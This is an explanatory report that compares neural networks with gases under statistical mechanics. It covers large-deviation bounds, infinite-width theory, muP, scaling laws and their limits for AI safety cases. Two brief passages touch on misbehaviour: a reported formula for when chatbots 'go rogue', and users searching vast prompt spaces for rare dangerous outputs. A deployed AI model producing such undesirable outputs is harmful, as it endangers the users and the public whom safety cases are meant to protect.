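# Are neural networks predictable in aggregate, as statistical mechanics makes gases predictable?

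## What makes a gas predictable, and what is the claim about neural networks?

Statistical mechanics derives the bulk behaviour of matter from the probable behaviour of its smallest parts. Its standard example is a gas. Newton's laws apply to molecules as well as to baseballs, as HyperPhysics' *Of Molecules and Baseballs* explains, but nobody can follow so many molecules one by one. Physicists mostly do without the full list of positions and velocities, called the microstate, and work with macroscopic quantities such as pressure and temperature, each of which summarises all the molecules in a single number. Engineers rely on the simple laws that connect these quantities.

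An artificial neural network, like a gas, has too many parts to track one by one. It is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its simple units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron adds up its inputs in proportions set by the weights, then passes a result to the next layer. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps meant to lower the loss, which is the average penalty for wrong predictions. For a language model, the penalty is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and nobody can tell by reading them what the model will do with a given piece of text.

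Some people who write about AI safety argue that humans cannot secure a matrix of 175 billion numbers. The comparison with gases began as a reply. By the same reasoning, humans could not secure an engine that holds 10²³ gas molecules, yet they build and run such engines every day, because a large collection of things often obeys laws much simpler than a full description of its parts. In its careful form, the reply answers only the objection that there are too many parts to measure. It leaves open whether anyone has found the laws for networks or will find the ones that matter for safety. Critics have answered that a single weight can matter to a network in a way that no single molecule matters to a gas, and that the training data plays little part in the best-developed theories of very wide networks. Others prefer to compare networks with the weather. The atmosphere is also a gas, and physicists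 can calculate the Earth's average temperature from its radiation balance, but they cannot forecast a particular storm two months ahead.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give the most developed scholarly version of the hope in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They argue that a mathematical theory of training, which they call "learning mechanics", is taking shape and resembles the mechanics of physics. They start from the fact that the architecture, the data, the task and the rule for updating the weights are all specified explicitly, and anyone who trains a network can record every weight at every step. In their view the obstacle is complexity, which physicists have dealt with before. They compare the limit of infinitely wide networks to the limit in which physicists treat a gas as infinitely large. They also compare the fitted formulas relating loss and model size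 to the laws of Boyle and Hooke. They hope the theory will eventually give AI safety work rigorous foundations. According to the paper, researchers in this area study coarse aggregate statistics and prefer accurate predictions of the average case to rigorous bounds on the worst case.

That preference matters because of how people in many industries argue that a dangerous machine is safe enough to use. They write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists cars with machine-learned components, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that have adopted the method. It also notes that the most capable AI systems meet the usual definition of a safety-critical system in some of their uses, since their failure could kill people or do major damage to property.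 *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into an argument, the evidence for it, an objective and a scope. The objective has to concern outcomes, so it is not enough to show that the developers followed a standard or used the best available tests.

A safety case for a steel pressure vessel fits this pattern. Its argument runs from temperature and density to pressure, its evidence includes tests of the steel, its objective is that the vessel will not burst, and its scope is a range of temperatures. It leaves out the chance that all the gas will rush to one end and burst the vessel there. This omission is sound because statistical mechanics predicts how unlikely such a large departure from the average is, as well as the average itself.

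### The average, and the bound on departures from it

A litre of gas at 0 °C and a pressure of one atmosphere holds about 2.7 × 10²² molecules. To a very good approximation, each molecule is equally likely to be in the left or right half of the container, wherever the others are. The number of molecules in the left half therefore has the same probability distribution as the number of heads in 2.7 × 10²² tosses of a fair coin.

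The average is one half, and at a fixed temperature pressure is proportional to density, so gauges on the two end walls should agree. The spread of the tosses determines how closely. If each toss scores 1 for heads and 0 for tails, its variance is 1/4. The variances of independent tosses add up, so N tosses have a variance of N/4 and a standard deviation of √N/2. For the litre, the standard deviation is about 8 × 10¹⁰ molecules. This is the typical size of a fluctuation, meaning the departure of a macroscopic quantity from its average. The left half holds 1.3 × 10²² molecules, so the typical fluctuation is about 6 parts in 10¹² of its contents, which is too small for any pressure gauge to register.

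An excess of 1% on the left would be more than a billion times larger than this typical fluctuation. To find its probability one has to count arrangements, and Touchette (2008), in *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics*, does so for a string of random bits, which is the same problem. There are 2ᴺ equally likely arrangements of N bits. The number of them in which a share r of the bits are ones is N! / [(rN)! ((1 − r)N)!]. For large N, Stirling's approximation replaces N! by Nᴺe⁻ᴺ. Most of the factors then cancel, and what remains is

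P(share = r) ≈ exp(−N I(r)), with I(r) = ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

The function I is zero at r = 1/2 and positive everywhere else. Near r = 1/2, it is approximately 2(r − 1/2)². A 1% excess in the left half means r = 0.505, which gives I = 5 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying I by the number of molecules, 2.7 × 10²², gives a probability of about exp(−1.3 × 10¹⁸). Written as a decimal, this has more than 10¹⁷ zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

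Mathematicians call I the rate function, and the general form, P(deviation) ~ exp(−N I), applies to much more than coins. In this report, a large-deviation bound is any statement that the probability of a given departure from the average shrinks exponentially with the number of parts. For independent coins, exp(−N I) is also a strict upper bound on the chance of a share of r or more (for r above one half) at every N. Touchette argues that the mathematics of all of statistical mechanics is the theory of large deviations, with entropy in the role of the rate function.

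A gas is predictable almost entirely because it has so many molecules. The table gives the chance of finding at least 60% of them on the left.

| Molecules | Typical fluctuation, as a share of the half's contents | Chance of 60% or more on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 38% |
| 100 | 10% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10,000 | 1% | about 10⁻⁸⁹ |
| 2.7 × 10²² (one litre) | 6 × 10⁻¹² | about exp(−5.4 × 10²⁰) |

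Ten gas molecules are often split unevenly between the two halves of a container, as *Entropy & Time*, a physics teaching page, points out. In a gas of 10²³ molecules, a deviation of one part in 10¹¹ is a little over six standard deviations. If the gas takes up a fresh arrangement every millisecond or so, one would expect a deviation of that size every few weeks. The page wrongly puts it at once in the history of the cosmos, though a deviation three times as large would be even rarer than that. *Mathematical Interlude*, a chapter of Stanford teaching notes, calculates the chance that all the oxygen in a room, some 10²⁶ molecules, is in the opposite half from the reader as one in 2 to the power 10²⁶. The formula gives the same answer, because I equals ln 2 when every molecule is on one side. The laws of motion allow this, but it is so improbable that predictions ruling it out "appear to be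 laws of Nature", in the words of the Open University's *Statistical mechanics*.

The average and the typical fluctuation do not determine the rate function, which matters for any attempt to apply the method elsewhere. Touchette works out the rate function I for averages of Gaussian quantities and for averages of exponentially distributed ones, and both kinds of quantity can have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of a hundred of either will nearly always lie between 0.8 and 1.2. At an average of 2, the Gaussian rate function is 0.5, which gives a probability of roughly exp(−50), or 2 × 10⁻²². The exponential one is 0.31, which gives roughly exp(−31), or 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The two collections look alike in everyday measurements but differ by a factor of more than a hundred million in the tail, the rare and extreme part of the distribution. Anyone who wants to bound a tail therefore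 has to know something about the parts themselves, or about the tail, beyond how steady the average has been.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The litre of gas is predictable because it meets five conditions. It has very many parts, they depend only weakly on one another, no single part has much effect on the whole, the gas is in equilibrium, and nobody is choosing the microstate.

A large network has enough parts to be predictable in aggregate. If GPT-3's 175 billion weights were independent coins, the probability of a 1% excess of heads would be about exp(−8.8 million). That is far larger than the probability for the litre of gas, but still far smaller than a safety engineer would require. Any difficulty with networks lies in the other conditions.

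Even a weak correlation between coins can stop their fluctuations from averaging out. Suppose that every pair of coins has a correlation of 0.0001, because some common cause tilts them all slightly towards heads or slightly towards tails. The independent part of the variation still averages out as N grows, but the shared tilt does not, so the typical fluctuation never falls below 1%, however many coins there are. If the tilt follows a bell curve, a 1% excess turns up about one time in six. With independent coins, the probability would be exp(−1.3 × 10¹⁸).

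Molecules avoid this because they collide only with what is next to them. Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, argues that this kind of restriction is why physics is learnable at all. If any group of parts could interact in its own way, a system of N parts would have about 2ᴺ possible interactions, too many to measure by experiment. If at most k parts interact at a time, the number grows only as a power of N, and if each part interacts only with its neighbours on a grid, it grows in proportion to N. For 100 parts, his formulas give about 10³⁰ interactions without any restriction, 4,950 if only pairs interact, and 300 if only neighbours on a three-dimensional grid do. Roberts is optimistic about treating networks as a physicist would, but a standard network layer lacks the strongest of these restrictions, locality in space, because every neuron receives input from every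 neuron in the layer before.

A macroscopic quantity can be predictable even when strong dependence makes the coin-toss calculation fail, if someone can measure that dependence. Physicists have long hoped to do for the brain what they did for gases, and there too the obstacle is that neighbouring neurons fire together. Discover's *The Hunt For The Laws Of Physics Behind Memory And Thought* describes work on the retina, reviewed by Leenoy Meshulam and William Bialek, in which researchers measured the correlations between pairs of cells and built them into the model. These models predict quite accurately how many neurons in a given set will be active. But researchers can't take the exponent from a textbook, because it now depends on correlations that they have to estimate.

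Predictability also requires that no single part count for much. Suppose one coin carries a tenth of the total weight in an average, and 10²² other coins share the rest. The average will differ by ten percentage points depending on how that one coin lands, and adding more small coins to share the remaining weight won't change this. Something similar happens when the parts are alike but each has a small chance of being enormous, as with insurance claims after earthquakes. If the total is far higher than expected, the most likely reason is a single gigantic claim, and the probability of such a total no longer falls exponentially with the number of claims.

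The litre calculation depends on equilibrium because it treats every arrangement as equally likely. This holds for a gas left undisturbed long enough to lose all trace of how it began, but not just after someone opens a valve. It can also fail for years in matter that seems settled. Some crystals persist until a speck of a different, more stable form appears, after which the old form becomes very hard to make. Abbott Laboratories had to take its capsules of the HIV drug ritonavir off the market in 1998 for this reason. Simon and colleagues compare the end of training with a physical system that settles at a low point of its energy. The comparison is awkward because a gas at equilibrium retains no trace of its past, while a network is useful only because its weights retain so much of the data that shaped them.

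The last condition, that something like chance selects the arrangement, is so obvious for gases that textbooks rarely mention it. Arrangements with all the air in the left half of a box are a tiny fraction of the total, but they exist in vast numbers, and a person with a pump can produce one in a few seconds. The calculation doesn't cover that case. For a language model, the input is the arrangement that someone can choose. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different prompts of a thousand tokens. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of those led to some dangerous output, there would still be about 10⁴⁵⁹⁹ of them for a determined user to look for.

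### What is being averaged in a network?

In the litre of gas, N is clearly the number of molecules. In a network, N could count at least four things: neurons, test inputs, training runs or deployed runs. An argument that holds for one may fail for the others, so we have to check each against the conditions separately.

Neurons are the closest counterpart to molecules. A layer of a large model has thousands or tens of thousands of them, and theories of very wide networks describe what happens as that number grows without bound. But molecules of one gas are interchangeable, whereas neurons come to do different jobs during training. Some physicists would deal with this by finding one part that can represent the rest. Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo claim to have derived a formula for when a chatbot's answers tip from acceptable to undesirable. They derived it from a single attention head,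 the component through which a model relates one token to others. Homeland Security Newswire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* reports that Johnson likens this to explaining a material through "one representative atom", and that the formula was right in 18 of 19 cases of tipping across seven openly available models. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, quoted in Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, thinks it is more like explaining a car by studying one spark plug. Nineteen cases are too few to settle which of them is right, because even if the cases were independent and fairly chosen, one miss in 19 is compatible with a true miss rate of more than 20%.

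The coin-toss calculation applies most directly to loss and benchmark scores, because they are averages over test inputs. If testers draw 10,000 questions at random and independently from a large pool, and a model answers about half of them correctly, its score will typically be within half a percentage point of its score on the whole pool. This holds only for the average over that pool, not for inputs from elsewhere, and the score gives very little information about kinds of failure too rare to appear in the 10,000 questions.

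Training runs differ by their seed, the random number that fixes a run's starting weights and the order of its data. Developers seldom train their largest models more than once, so they can't average over many runs. The hope is that loss is self-averaging, a physicist's term for a quantity that takes nearly the same value in every large system prepared in the same way. Air pressure is self-averaging, so one litre of air is enough to measure it. In *kh's shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer kh takes this view of loss. kh argues that gradient descent, the usual training method, does not find the best possible weights, so if runs from different seeds end with similar losses, that is an effect of large numbers rather than evidence that they reached the same optimum. Two such runs could still have quite different microstates, and other properties that matter, including rare bad behaviour,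 may not be as steady from seed to seed as loss.

A safety case is about deployed runs, the occasions when people or programs actually use the model, and there can be billions of them. These runs are not independent in the way that molecules are, because every copy of a model has the same weights and therefore the same flaws, and because users choose the inputs, sometimes to cause a failure. A single run may also be able to do serious damage, whereas a gas becomes dangerous only when a great many molecules depart from the average together. If a model failed once in a million runs, independently each time, a billion runs would produce about a thousand failures, and that number would be predictable to within a few per cent. Whether those failures were acceptable in a safety case would depend on how much damage one failure could do.

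## What do theories of very wide networks predict?

Theory is best developed for averages over a network's neurons. This theory describes what happens to a layer as its width n, the number of neurons in it, grows without bound. Networks have more than one such infinite-width limit. The hidden layers learn during training in one limit but not in another, and for a network with one hidden layer, which of the two applies depends on how one scales the output.

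### Random weights and the central limit theorem

The simplest case is an untrained network with one hidden layer. Neuron i combines the input x with its own list of weights wᵢ, applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to the result, and passes it on to the output with a weight aᵢ:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)

Suppose we draw every weight independently from a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero. The n terms of the sum are then independent, with the same distribution and a mean of zero. If each term has variance σ², the sum has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by √n divides its variance by n, so f(x) has variance σ² at any width. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of f(x) over random draws of the weights approaches a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ² as n grows.

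By the same argument, the outputs for two inputs x and x′ are jointly Gaussian. Their covariance is K(x, x′) = E[a²] E[φ(w·x) φ(w·x′)], where E is the average over the random weights. A random function of this kind is called a Gaussian process, and K is its kernel, which measures how similarly the network responds to two inputs. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes the extension to deep networks, in which a short formula that contains no individual weights gives each layer's kernel from the previous layer's.

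The output f(x) is still unpredictable. Two seeds give outputs that differ by an amount of order σ however wide the network is, so the output is not self-averaging. The kernel, which is an average over neurons, is self-averaging. If φ is the common choice ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, and each w·x has a standard bell-curve distribution, then the average of the squared neuron outputs is 1/2. Its typical fluctuation from seed to seed, as a share of that average, is √(5/n), or 22% at a width of 100 and 2.2% at a width of 10,000.

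The theory makes testable predictions even about untrained networks. Bahri, Kadmon and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning*, review work on random deep networks that found a sharp boundary between two kinds of behaviour. If the weights are small compared with the biases (constants that each neuron adds to its input), two similar inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. If the weights are large, the two inputs move apart exponentially with depth, as neighbouring trajectories do in a chaotic physical system. Physicists can calculate the boundary from the variances of the weights and biases alone. They can therefore predict when a network will be chaotic, and chaos is a reason to expect the network's individual outputs to be hard to predict.

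### The neural tangent kernel

Training changes the weights, and Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out what this does to a very wide network. Write θ for the full list of weights and θ₀ for their starting values. For small changes in the weights, the output is approximately linear in them:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f lists how much the output changes per unit change in each weight. Gradient descent moves the weights a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss L, which is −Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∂L/∂f(xᵢ), summed over the training examples xᵢ. Substituting this into the linear formula gives the change in the output at any input x:

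df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) ∂L/∂f(xᵢ), with Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. When training corrects the output on example xᵢ, it also changes the output at x in proportion to Θ(x, xᵢ).

The linear formula becomes exact at infinite width because each weight barely moves. In the network above, changing a single weight by one unit changes the output by about 1/√n, so gradient descent also moves the weight by about 1/√n. Each weight therefore changes the output by about 1/n, and across all the neurons these changes add up to order one. At a width of 10,000, a typical weight moves by about 1% of its starting size. The NTK is also a sum over neurons, each contributing about 1/n, so its variation from seed to seed vanishes as the width grows. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the infinite-width limit the NTK converges to an explicit function and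 stays constant throughout training.

For squared-error loss one can then solve the training process exactly. If r is the list of errors on the training examples, then dr/dt = −Θr. Each eigenvector of the kernel matrix is a pattern of errors that shrinks at its own rate, as exp(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue. Patterns with large eigenvalues disappear first. At the end of training, the prediction for a new input x is

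f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)),

where X stands for the training inputs, y for the correct answers and f₀ for the untrained network. This is kernel regression, a standard statistical method that predicts a new answer from a weighted combination of known ones. A search through billions of weights has become a problem in linear algebra.

The NTK is accurate for linearised networks. Simon and colleagues explain that theorists can use it to predict these networks' average test error once they know the structure of the data. It also reproduces double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as models get larger. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models also stay close to the linear regime during fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further for a narrower purpose.

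In the NTK limit, a hidden neuron responds to a given input in the same way after training as before, so the network never learns features from its data. As a result, the theory can greatly overestimate how many training examples a network needs. Suppose the right answer is the cube of one particular combination of 1,000 input numbers. There are about 167 million different cubic terms in 1,000 variables, and a kernel with no preferred direction has to fit them all. A network that can adjust its neurons to respond to the relevant combination needs far fewer examples, as theorists have proved for several simple cases.

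### The mean-field limit

The alternative is to divide the output by n instead of √n:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)

The random terms now cancel almost entirely. The starting output has a typical size of σ/√n, which vanishes as the network grows, so f(x) is self-averaging. To produce an output of order one, the neurons have to line up with the task, and each of them has to move a long way. (The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, has to grow in proportion to n to allow this.)

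In the limit, theorists stop following single neurons and follow the distribution ρ(a, w), which gives the proportion of neurons with each combination of weights. Physicists describe a gas by its density in the same way. Huang and Deng give the equation of motion:

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ)

For squared-error loss, Ψ(a, w) is the average over the data of (f(x) − y) a φ(w·x). Each neuron moves downhill on Ψ, which depends on the errors of the whole network and therefore on all the other neurons. The others affect it only through their average, and its own share of that average is 1/n. By construction, then, no single neuron has much effect in the limit, which is one of the conditions that make a gas predictable. The limit can also describe neurons that take on different functions, since these occupy different regions of the distribution. For deep networks, a more elaborate version called dynamical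 mean-field theory replaces all the neurons in a layer with one representative neuron, whose behavior depends on random noise and its own past.

Theorists call training "lazy" when the features stay fixed and "rich" when they change. The distinction also applies to networks of ordinary size. Simon and colleagues show this by reproducing an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and others, in which a network of 200 hidden neurons is trained to imitate a "teacher" network with only three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the neurons' weights grew and gathered around the three directions the teacher used. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. They compare this to metal, which springs back after a small force but changes its internal structure under a large one. Both networks learned the task, so the difference between their microstates could not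 be seen from the loss alone.

### Tuning a large model on a small one

The clearest practical success of this theory concerns the learning rate, which developers have to choose before training. A bad choice wastes the run, and training the largest models is too expensive to try many values. Under the usual conventions, developers also cannot copy the best value from a small model, because the best value shrinks as the network gets wider.

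A learning rate that suits a narrow network is too large for a wide one because of how each hidden neuron adds up its d inputs. The random starting weights partly cancel, so their total effect grows as √d, but the changes that training makes to those weights all push in the same direction, so their effect grows as d. Greg Yang and Edward Hu's maximal update parameterisation, or muP, specifies how the starting weights and learning rates in each part of a network must scale with width for features to keep changing at the same pace. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) gives the learning rate of the hidden layers as a base value divided by the width. A developer who finds the best rate at width 256 can therefore divide it by 32 for those layers and train at width 8,192. For transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, Simon and colleagues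 reproduce a result in which the best base value stays nearly constant across widths under muP but drifts steadily downwards under the usual conventions.

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves the idea for networks without the nonlinear function φ. Under μP, the best learning rate for any fixed number of training steps converges to a nonzero constant as the width grows. It doesn't under the standard or NTK scaling.

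It is less clear whether the theory explains the success in real models. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found in a large set of experiments that the assumptions behind muP hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, stability comes from weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They conclude that muP mainly makes the start of training gentler, and that developers could largely replace it by raising the learning rate more gradually. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise cites research in which the benefit appears mostly early in training and lasts only if developers adjust the weight decay. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) instead traces the advantage to the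 much higher learning rate that muP gives the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Raising that one rate under the usual conventions made transfer essentially as good as with muP.

So a prediction from the infinite-width limit works in practice, perhaps for reasons other than those that led to it. Engineers can use the prediction without knowing why it works, because a badly chosen learning rate shows up in the loss within the same run. Anyone using such a rule in a safety case would need the right explanation to know where the rule stops working.

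### Corrections for finite width

Real networks have layers of finite width n, and how far they depart from the infinite-width limit depends on both width and depth. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), by Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin, is the standard treatment. It starts from the infinite-width limit and adds corrections in powers of 1/n, as physicists do for particles that interact weakly. The ratio of depth to width controls the size of the corrections. When the ratio is small, the infinite-width description is nearly right and the first correction removes most of the error. The method fails as the ratio approaches one, because the corrections become as large as the infinite-width result itself.

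Depth matters because random fluctuations compound from layer to layer. Each layer of a random ReLU network multiplies the squared size of the signal by an average over n neurons, which fluctuates by √(5/n), as calculated above. Over L layers, the variance of the logarithm of the squared size grows to about 5L/n. With 100 layers, the squared size typically varies from seed to seed by a little over 20% if the width is 10,000, and by a factor of about nine if the width is 100. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so its depth-to-width ratio is 1/128. This low ratio is encouraging, but the formula is for plain networks, and GPT-3 has additional connections and rescaling steps that keep the size of its signals under control.

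Finite width matters most in the tail of the output distribution. In the Gaussian limit, the one-hidden-layer ReLU network with random weights drawn from a standard bell curve has a probability of about 10⁻⁹ of giving an output more than six standard deviations above zero. At width 100, the calculated probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁸, fifty times higher, although a plot of typical outputs would look like a bell curve. At width 10,000, it is only about 8% higher than in the Gaussian limit, but the excess grows further out in the tail.

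The mean-field limit is no more reliable for predicting rare events. Huang and Deng describe recent theorems on networks trained with extra random noise, which bound how far n neurons are from behaving like n independent draws from the ideal distribution. The theorems use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. After long enough training, and if the loss meets certain mathematical conditions, the divergence per neuron is at most of order 1/n. This is a strong result for averages over neurons, but the total divergence D, over all n neurons, need not shrink as n grows. If an event has probability q in the ideal network, a general inequality guarantees only that its probability in the real one is below (D + ln 2)/ln(1/q). If D is 1 and q is exp(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, this bound is just under 1.7%. The event may be much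 rarer than that, but this theorem can't establish it.

The simplest theories hold the training data fixed as the width goes to infinity, whereas developers increase the data along with the model. A network in this limit can fit its training data perfectly, and as Simon and colleagues note, such limits do not reproduce how loss improves with model size. Theories that let data and width grow together are harder and less complete.

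### Training is not equilibrium

Today's theories inherit their interest in the typical case from physicists who counted the microstates of networks, meaning the possible settings of their weights. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, trace this method to Elizabeth Gardner's work in the late 1980s. She took a single neuron with N weights and asked what fraction of all possible weight settings would classify P random patterns correctly. Each new pattern rules out some settings. When N and P are both large, the logarithm of the typical fraction depends only on the ratio P/N, and no solutions remain once that ratio passes 2. A neuron with 1,000 weights can therefore store about 2,000 random patterns, almost regardless of which patterns they are. If each weight can only be +1 or −1, the limit is about 830. Sebastian Seung, Haim Sompolinsky and Naftali Tishby (1992), in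 *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, used the same kind of average to calculate how the error on new examples falls as the training set grows.

Gardner's method treats all permitted weight settings as equally likely, just as the calculation for the litre of gas treats arrangements of molecules. Training, however, favours some settings over others. Gabrié and colleagues report that, in shallow networks that classify random patterns, efficient learning algorithms do not find the most numerous solutions. They end up in unusual regions where many solutions lie close together. Counting therefore wrongly predicts which weights training will produce in these networks, although it works for a gas.

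Huang and Deng explain why ordinary training doesn't reach equilibrium. Each training step uses a small random batch of examples, which adds random kicks to the weights' downhill motion. If the kicks were equally strong in every direction and at every point, the weights would settle into the distribution that physicists use for matter at a fixed temperature. The probability of a microstate would be proportional to exp(−L/T), where L is the loss and T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The loss alone would then determine the relative probability of any two microstates. In real training, the kicks tend to be stronger in directions where the loss curves steeply, and they change as the weights move. The weights can keep circulating after the loss has levelled off.

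This changes how strongly the learning rate affects rare events, such as escapes from a valley in the loss. At equilibrium, the escape time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the temperature. If that ratio is 20, halving the learning rate, and so the temperature, makes an escape about 500 million times rarer. Huang and Deng cite an analysis by Takashi Mori and colleagues in which the escape rate instead depends on the learning rate through a power law. With an illustrative exponent of 5, halving the learning rate would make an escape only 32 times rarer. Researchers also disagree about how often unusually large kicks occur. These kicks would shorten the wait further.

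### The learning mechanics programme

In 2020, Bahri and colleagues described the field as "far from any such mature theory", meaning one that engineers could use to design networks. Six years later, Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence that their learning mechanics is becoming such a theory. The first is that theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Networks without the function φ, for example, learn the strongest patterns in the data first. The second is the existence of informative limits, especially infinite width. The third is that simple empirical laws connect macroscopic quantities, and the best known of these are the scaling laws for loss. The fourth is theories of training settings, such as muP. The fifth is that some behaviour recurs across very different systems. For instance, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures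 when they start from the same random noise.

One of the empirical laws is what theorists hope for, a macroscopic law with a mechanism behind it. It concerns sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Along a direction with curvature h, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h exceeds 2/η, the weights overshoot the minimum by more at each step and so oscillate ever more widely. In experiments that used the whole data set at every step, sharpness rose to about 2/η and then stayed there, in several architectures and at many learning rates. Theorists have since shown how the oscillations push the weights towards regions where sharpness is lower. But nobody can yet explain quantitatively why sharpness rises in the first place in realistic networks.

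Much of this work relies on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that a real network roughly approximates an infinite one, as a computer simulation of a fluid on a grid approximates the continuous fluid. A larger network is then like a finer grid, and finite size generally worsens performance but reduces computation. They admit that nobody has made the hypothesis precise or proved it, and say that a general benefit of finite size would refute it if developers could not get that benefit in any other way. Huang and Deng are more cautious and expect a hierarchy of partial theories, each with its own range. They point out that there is still no quantitative account of the crossover between lazy and rich training at realistic widths, nor a unified treatment of modern language models.

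The programme's preference for accurate averages over worst-case bounds is reasonable, because deep networks perform far better than the guarantees of classical learning theory, which held for any data, can explain. Physics has no worst-case bound for a gas either, but it does have the rate function. Learning mechanics has many results about averages and some about typical fluctuations, but nothing comparable to the rate function for the behaviour of a trained language model. Simon and colleagues also expect their theory to fail for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special networks. Unusual inputs pose a similar difficulty for a safety case.

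### How much of the data enters the theory?

Some critics doubt that even a finished theory of this kind would help with safety, because so little of it depends on the training data. The infinite-width NTK depends on the architecture and the starting weights, so it is the same whether the network trains on an encyclopedia or on random characters. The muP rules for the learning rate don't change with the data either. On this view, the theory cannot explain any behaviour that arises only from training on meaningful data.

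Defenders reply that mean-field theory does depend on data. The equation for Ψ confirms this, because the landscape on which the neurons move is an average over the training examples. Even NTK theory can distinguish between some datasets that have the same kernel. Shuffling the correct answers among the training examples leaves the kernel unchanged but spreads the errors over patterns with small eigenvalues. The theory correctly predicts that the network will then learn more slowly and give useless answers on new examples.

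The critics still have a narrower point. The data enter these equations as a distribution, and in the cases theorists can solve, only a few coarse statistics of that distribution affect the result. Simon and colleagues agree that the field needs a theory of data as well as a theory of learning, and they list it among their open problems. They mention some regularities that natural data share, such as Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency falls off as a power of its rank. But shuffling all the words in a book doesn't change how well it obeys Zipf's law. Similarly, two sets of training conversations that differ only in whether the assistant answers or refuses a few dangerous requests could match in nearly every such statistic.

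## How lawful is a network's average loss?

Theorists who start from the architecture struggle to include the training data in their equations. Scaling laws avoid this problem because they are fitted to measurements. A developer trains many small models, records the final loss of each and fits a formula to the results. The developer then uses the formula to forecast the loss of a model that is too expensive to train more than once.

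For a language model, the penalty on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. Single penalties vary widely, but if they were independent and had a standard deviation of 3, their average over ten million tokens would typically vary by only about 0.001. The coin-toss argument therefore explains why developers can measure one model's loss so precisely, but not why they should be able to calculate a large model's loss from those of small ones. No theorem about large numbers guarantees this regularity across models, which is called a scaling law.

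### The formula

The first widely used fits for language models were pure power laws. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, loss is proportional to compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training) raised to the power −0.054, so ten times the compute lowers loss by about 12%. Such a curve approaches zero as compute grows, but real loss cannot, because nobody can predict every next word. The paper also identified a point, far beyond the models it studied, where two of its equations contradict each other. Kaplan and colleagues expected their predictions to fail before then.

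Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probability of every next token, so it measures the unpredictability of the text itself. The term A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants to more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

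The exponent depends on whether the formula includes a floor, E, below which the loss cannot fall. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published fits and finds compute exponents of about 0.05 in nearly all those without a floor. With E subtracted, the remaining loss falls with an exponent of about 0.154, so ten times the compute reduces that part by 30%.

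The model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, Chinchilla, makes a good worked example. It has 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later fitted to part of the same data, the prediction is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974.

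A loss of 1.974 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%. More than nine-tenths of that loss is E, which no developer can reduce. A 1% error in the predicted loss is therefore an error of more than 10% in the part that training can change.

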